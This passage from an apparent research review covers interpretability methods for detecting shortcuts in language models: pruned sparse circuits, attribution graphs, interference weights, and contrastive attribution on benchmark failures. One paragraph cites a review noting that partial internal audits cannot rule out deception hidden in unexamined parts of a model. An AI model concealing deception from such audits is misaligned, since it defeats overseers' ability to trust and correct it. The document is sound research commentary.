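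Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with mean ablation and acknowledge that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives a reason to be careful. Drori trained similar models on stories and pruned them on prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two people in these prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching it to the first name, as it should, or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender.

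The larger of the models Drori studied closely was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same. It can't have relied mainly on the second name, because that rule always fails when the genders are the same. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did the task well. Many of those circuits were almost never right when the genders were the same, so pruning had found a shortcut that the model didn't depend on.

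Pruning even found a circuit for a meaningless task. Drori asked for the word "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit with about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10. A search for a small, accurate circuit can evidently find one that the full model doesn't use, because removing the other parts changes how the remaining ones work. In some of Drori's circuits, a node that responded to men's names in the original model responded to women's names after pruning.

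Drori tried to prevent this by keeping the factors that rescale the residual stream at their original values. Circuits from the larger model then worked better on new prompts, but those from a smaller model worked worse. Drori had also set missing nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that using the nodes' average values might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on a particular combination of missing nodes.

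### Fixed attention and false shortcuts

Attribution graphs aren't built by pruning for the right answer, so they may avoid this problem, but they have others. The usual kind treats the attention weights as fixed for the prompt, so a graph can show what an attention head copied from a word but not why it attended to that word.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered mistakes by patching only the signals that direct the name movers' attention. A graph with fixed attention would show the heads copying the wrong name but not how the object directed their attention to it. A shortcut can also work this way, by making a head attend to the wrong part of a question.

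Gao and colleagues describe a later method by Kamath and others that also traces how queries and keys combine to direct attention. They call it progress but say it doesn't usually give a simple explanation, because several heads tend to contribute jointly.

The features in a graph can create a different error. Some researchers, including Lindsey and colleagues in their work on the Dallas question, take these features from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP blocks and lets a feature in one layer contribute directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model whose true logical steps were known. The transcoders could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs.

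An attribution graph could therefore show a shortcut where the model had worked through several steps. A toy model can't show how often this happens in a large one, but it does make the direct link from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas graph less certain. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the route through Texas by swapping in California, but they didn't test the direct link as specifically, so some of it could be a product of the replacement model. Blocking that link in the original model would be one way to check.

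### Connections that only look meaningful

Researchers could avoid tracing one prompt at a time if they could read a model's connections directly from its weights. One difficulty is that a model represents far more tokens and features than its residual stream has dimensions. Their vectors have to overlap, so strong connections can appear between unrelated tokens and features. Researchers call these connections interference weights.

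In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. When the model was completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", the correct next token was "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favoured "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection could only make the predictions worse.

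The researchers measured how much each connection changed the model's output probabilities, which took fairly little compute. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and "utions" ranked far below them. In the middle of the range, however, helpful and harmful connections were mixed, so this measure couldn't separate them. Removing a connection and measuring the change in the loss shows whether it helps, but testing a sample of about 1,100 this way took a billion tokens of text. Testing all 331 million would take far too much compute, even for this tiny model.

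Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but still left about 100 million connections. In another sample, nearly half of all connections helped on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking them would produce a model simple enough to read. They think a different choice of features is more promising, but they haven't found one.

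A strong connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" in a model's weights would be weak evidence of a memorised shortcut, because other paths might always outweigh it. Weight-sparse training avoids much of this uncertainty because most connections don't exist, which *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes as its big advantage. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

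## Attribution applied to real benchmarks

Researchers usually apply attribution to short prompts written for the purpose, such as the sentences about Mary and John. Benchmark questions can be thousands of tokens long, and an answer can go wrong at any point. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to find out why small models fail on four public benchmarks.

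| Benchmark | What it tests | Average input (tokens) | Failures | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with apps and tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

The GAIA2 failures came from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and the others from a version with 0.6 billion. The researchers turned off the models' thinking sections except on GAIA2.

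### One wrong token and one right one

A failed answer may contain hundreds of tokens, so Tan and colleagues narrow the question to a single choice: why did the model write this token instead of that one? One IFEval prompt asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and", which would have kept to the rule. They then explained the difference

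Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

To choose the pair, four language models each pick the first token at which the answer goes wrong, and people check the cases where at least two agree. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models chose the same token in 56 to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89%. The right token is the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten that would lead to a correct answer. If there is none, the researchers look at the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and then choose one by hand. The model must recover once it has the right token, and Δ must be more than 1, so the wrong token is at least 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

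The researchers then pass Δ back through the layers with AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation. A token with positive relevance pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and one with negative relevance pushed it towards the right one. A single backward pass gives the relevance of every token at every layer, and the researchers show these values as a heatmap over the input.

An attribution graph also has to show which states passed relevance to which others, which takes many more backward passes. Tan and colleagues run several at once. Each node in their graph is the whole residual stream at one token and layer, instead of a single feature as in the Dallas graph. Even so, computation time rises quickly with input length. For an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the input sixfold, from 252 to 1,508 tokens, increased the time about fortyfold, from 0.3 to 13 seconds.

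### The failures that qualify

The percentages in the table correspond to about 196 usable cases out of 926, or 21%. (The paper's counts don't fully agree. An appendix gives 57 usable cases for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, while the table implies about 145.)

On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers had to leave out about two-thirds of the failures because they couldn't find a correct token that met their conditions. On EvalPlus, they couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43% of failures.

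This selection favours failures that the model could have avoided by changing one token, and leaves out many where it lacked the necessary knowledge or small errors built up. A model that follows a bad heuristic throughout a problem would probably go wrong again after one correction, so the selection would drop that failure but keep a slip in an otherwise sound solution. Shortcuts may therefore be less common in the usable fifth than in the rest.

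The method also starts from wrong answers, so it misses shortcuts that lead to right ones. An examiner could apply it to a right answer, for example by comparing "Austin" with "Houston". But the heatmap would probably highlight "Dallas" whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, because both routes start from the same word.

### What attribution revealed

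Tan and colleagues judged by eye whether attribution explained each failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone was enough to explain the failure in most usable cases. It was enough in 34 (60%) of the 57 cases in the appendix. If that share held for all usable cases, heatmaps alone would explain about one in eight of the original 926 failures.

The most common diagnosis was that the model had given a relevant word too little weight. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" in the prompt didn't push Qwen3-0.6B away from writing a comma, but it did push the 4-billion-parameter version away. The diagnosis partly restates the failure, since a model that writes a forbidden comma has given the ban too little weight. But the heatmap helps distinguish a model that ignored an instruction from one that responded to it but was pulled more strongly the other way.

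These judgments were also rather subjective. When two annotators judged whether attribution explained each failure, they initially agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of EvalPlus cases.

Tan and colleagues tested the heatmaps by hiding the highest-ranked input tokens in 60 failures. Hiding an average of 1.7 tokens made the model drop the wrong token every time. With ordinary gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and didn't always work. This is good evidence that the highlighted tokens influenced the choice, although the model didn't necessarily switch to the right token. The test can't confirm the most common diagnosis, that the model ignored a word, because hiding an ignored word should change nothing.

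MATH had the largest share of usable cases, but many of them remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A graph of whole residual-stream states can show which tokens made the 0 more likely, but not how the model estimated the power. Tan and colleagues' method is weakest on calculation, where an examiner would most want to know whether the model worked out the answer. They suggest tracing such errors through individual neurons.

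Another MATH graph looked more like a shortcut because most of the relevance came from the start-of-sequence marker and very little from the reasoning in the text. The researchers conclude that a built-in bias outweighed the reasoning. However, models often attend heavily to this marker whatever the task, so the pattern is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### A close contest between two tokens

In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for two names for a tonic, with the keyword "brand" each time, followed by a name in double angle brackets. The prompt's next paragraph began "First repeat the request above word for word". Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but when it should have started its answer, it wrote "First", apparently continuing to copy the prompt. Tan and colleagues compared "First" with "<<", the opening brackets, and found a Δ of 5.25, which means "First" was about 190 times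 as likely as "<<".

The heatmap didn't explain the error, because the model had clearly responded to the words about brackets. The graph showed how the balance changed from layer to layer:

- Up to layer 15, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grew at similar rates.
- At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" in favour of the right choice jumped from 6.7 to 14.0, as it gathered information from words such as "brackets". This put it ahead of "First".
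- "First" then made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" did so at layers 22 and 24. The total from "First" was larger.

So the model had not simply missed the instruction. This result is more informative than the heatmap, but it doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks made the late contributions. A much stronger test would be to block the output of the induction head that may have been copying the next word of the prompt. If it was, "<<" should become the top prediction.

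The example also shows that the choice of pair matters. The prompt asks for the keyword "brand" before each name, so "brand" may have been a better continuation than "<<". Tan and colleagues tried three other correct tokens in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. The set of tokens favouring the error therefore seems fairly stable, but the set supporting the alternative could change more.

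### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues tested the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B failed. The larger models corrected most of them. In the corrected cases, relevance became more negative, meaning more favourable to the right token, across the instruction, the rest of the request, and the answer so far. It hardly changed in the cases that stayed wrong. The researchers conclude that the larger models genuinely improved instead of exploiting misleading cues.

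The evidence for this is weak. Relevance propagation divides up Δ, so if Δ falls from +2 to −3, the total relevance must fall by roughly 5, whatever the reason. A larger model that had memorised the right continuation would show the same change. According to the paper's appendix, the negative total reflects the corrected logit difference. The change in the instruction's relevance is more informative, since it was not negative in the smallest model, but the other two parts changed in the same direction.

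The choice of cases also favours the larger models. The researchers picked questions that the smallest model got wrong, so almost any other model would do better on them. When the smallest model's top ten contained no suitable correct token, they took one from the top ten of a larger model, which could be one of the models they later compared. In one MATH example, the average relevance did not improve steadily with model size, going from 0.69 to −1.29, 0.17 and −0.04 as the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

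The same problem affects the study of Olmo 3, an open model with published training checkpoints. Failures from an early checkpoint gradually disappeared as training continued, and relevance shifted along with Δ. A simple behavioural test would reveal more about the reason. If a model avoids commas because of the ban, it should use them again when the examiner removes the ban.

### Interpretation as part of evaluation

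*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trustworthy explanation of how a model works would itself be an evaluation. It could identify the cause of a known failure, expose a faulty method behind a correct answer, and predict failures that no test has yet produced. Researchers found the shortcuts in natural language inference by experimenting with the questions, but a good method for examining the model's internals might have found them without anyone devising the right test.

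They set three standards for such explanations. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, holding across repeated analyses and different kinds of input. And it must predict what the model will do in new conditions.

Their example is a neuron in a translation model that is active when the model chooses a masculine word for "doctor". If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man". Only a neuron that represents "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which it is, an examiner has to find sentences where only one of the two applies, just as Liao and Liang had to separate the most recent value from the rarest.

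The standards of being reproducible, falsifiable and predictive can be met in simple cases. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that long lists would make a model close too few brackets, and they did. But Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Probes come closest, because they are rated as reproducible and perhaps as falsifiable and predictive. Attention maps fail on all three. The ratings don't cover circuit tracing, though Lee and colleagues note that interventions often affect several behaviours at once and have different effects on similar inputs.

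In their review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues argue that only an internal method could show that a model lacks a capability, since output tests can only show that it has one. But they doubt that current methods can do this. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Shortcuts could be missed in the same way. The review recommends that every report state how much of the model the analysis covered.

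Even a careful explanation of a network may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a commercial language model. Most circuit methods also explain one token at a time, while an agent's answer to a GAIA2 task may depend on thousands of tokens.

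### An agent that already knows the circuit

AI agents could reduce the labour by running the experiments themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1.
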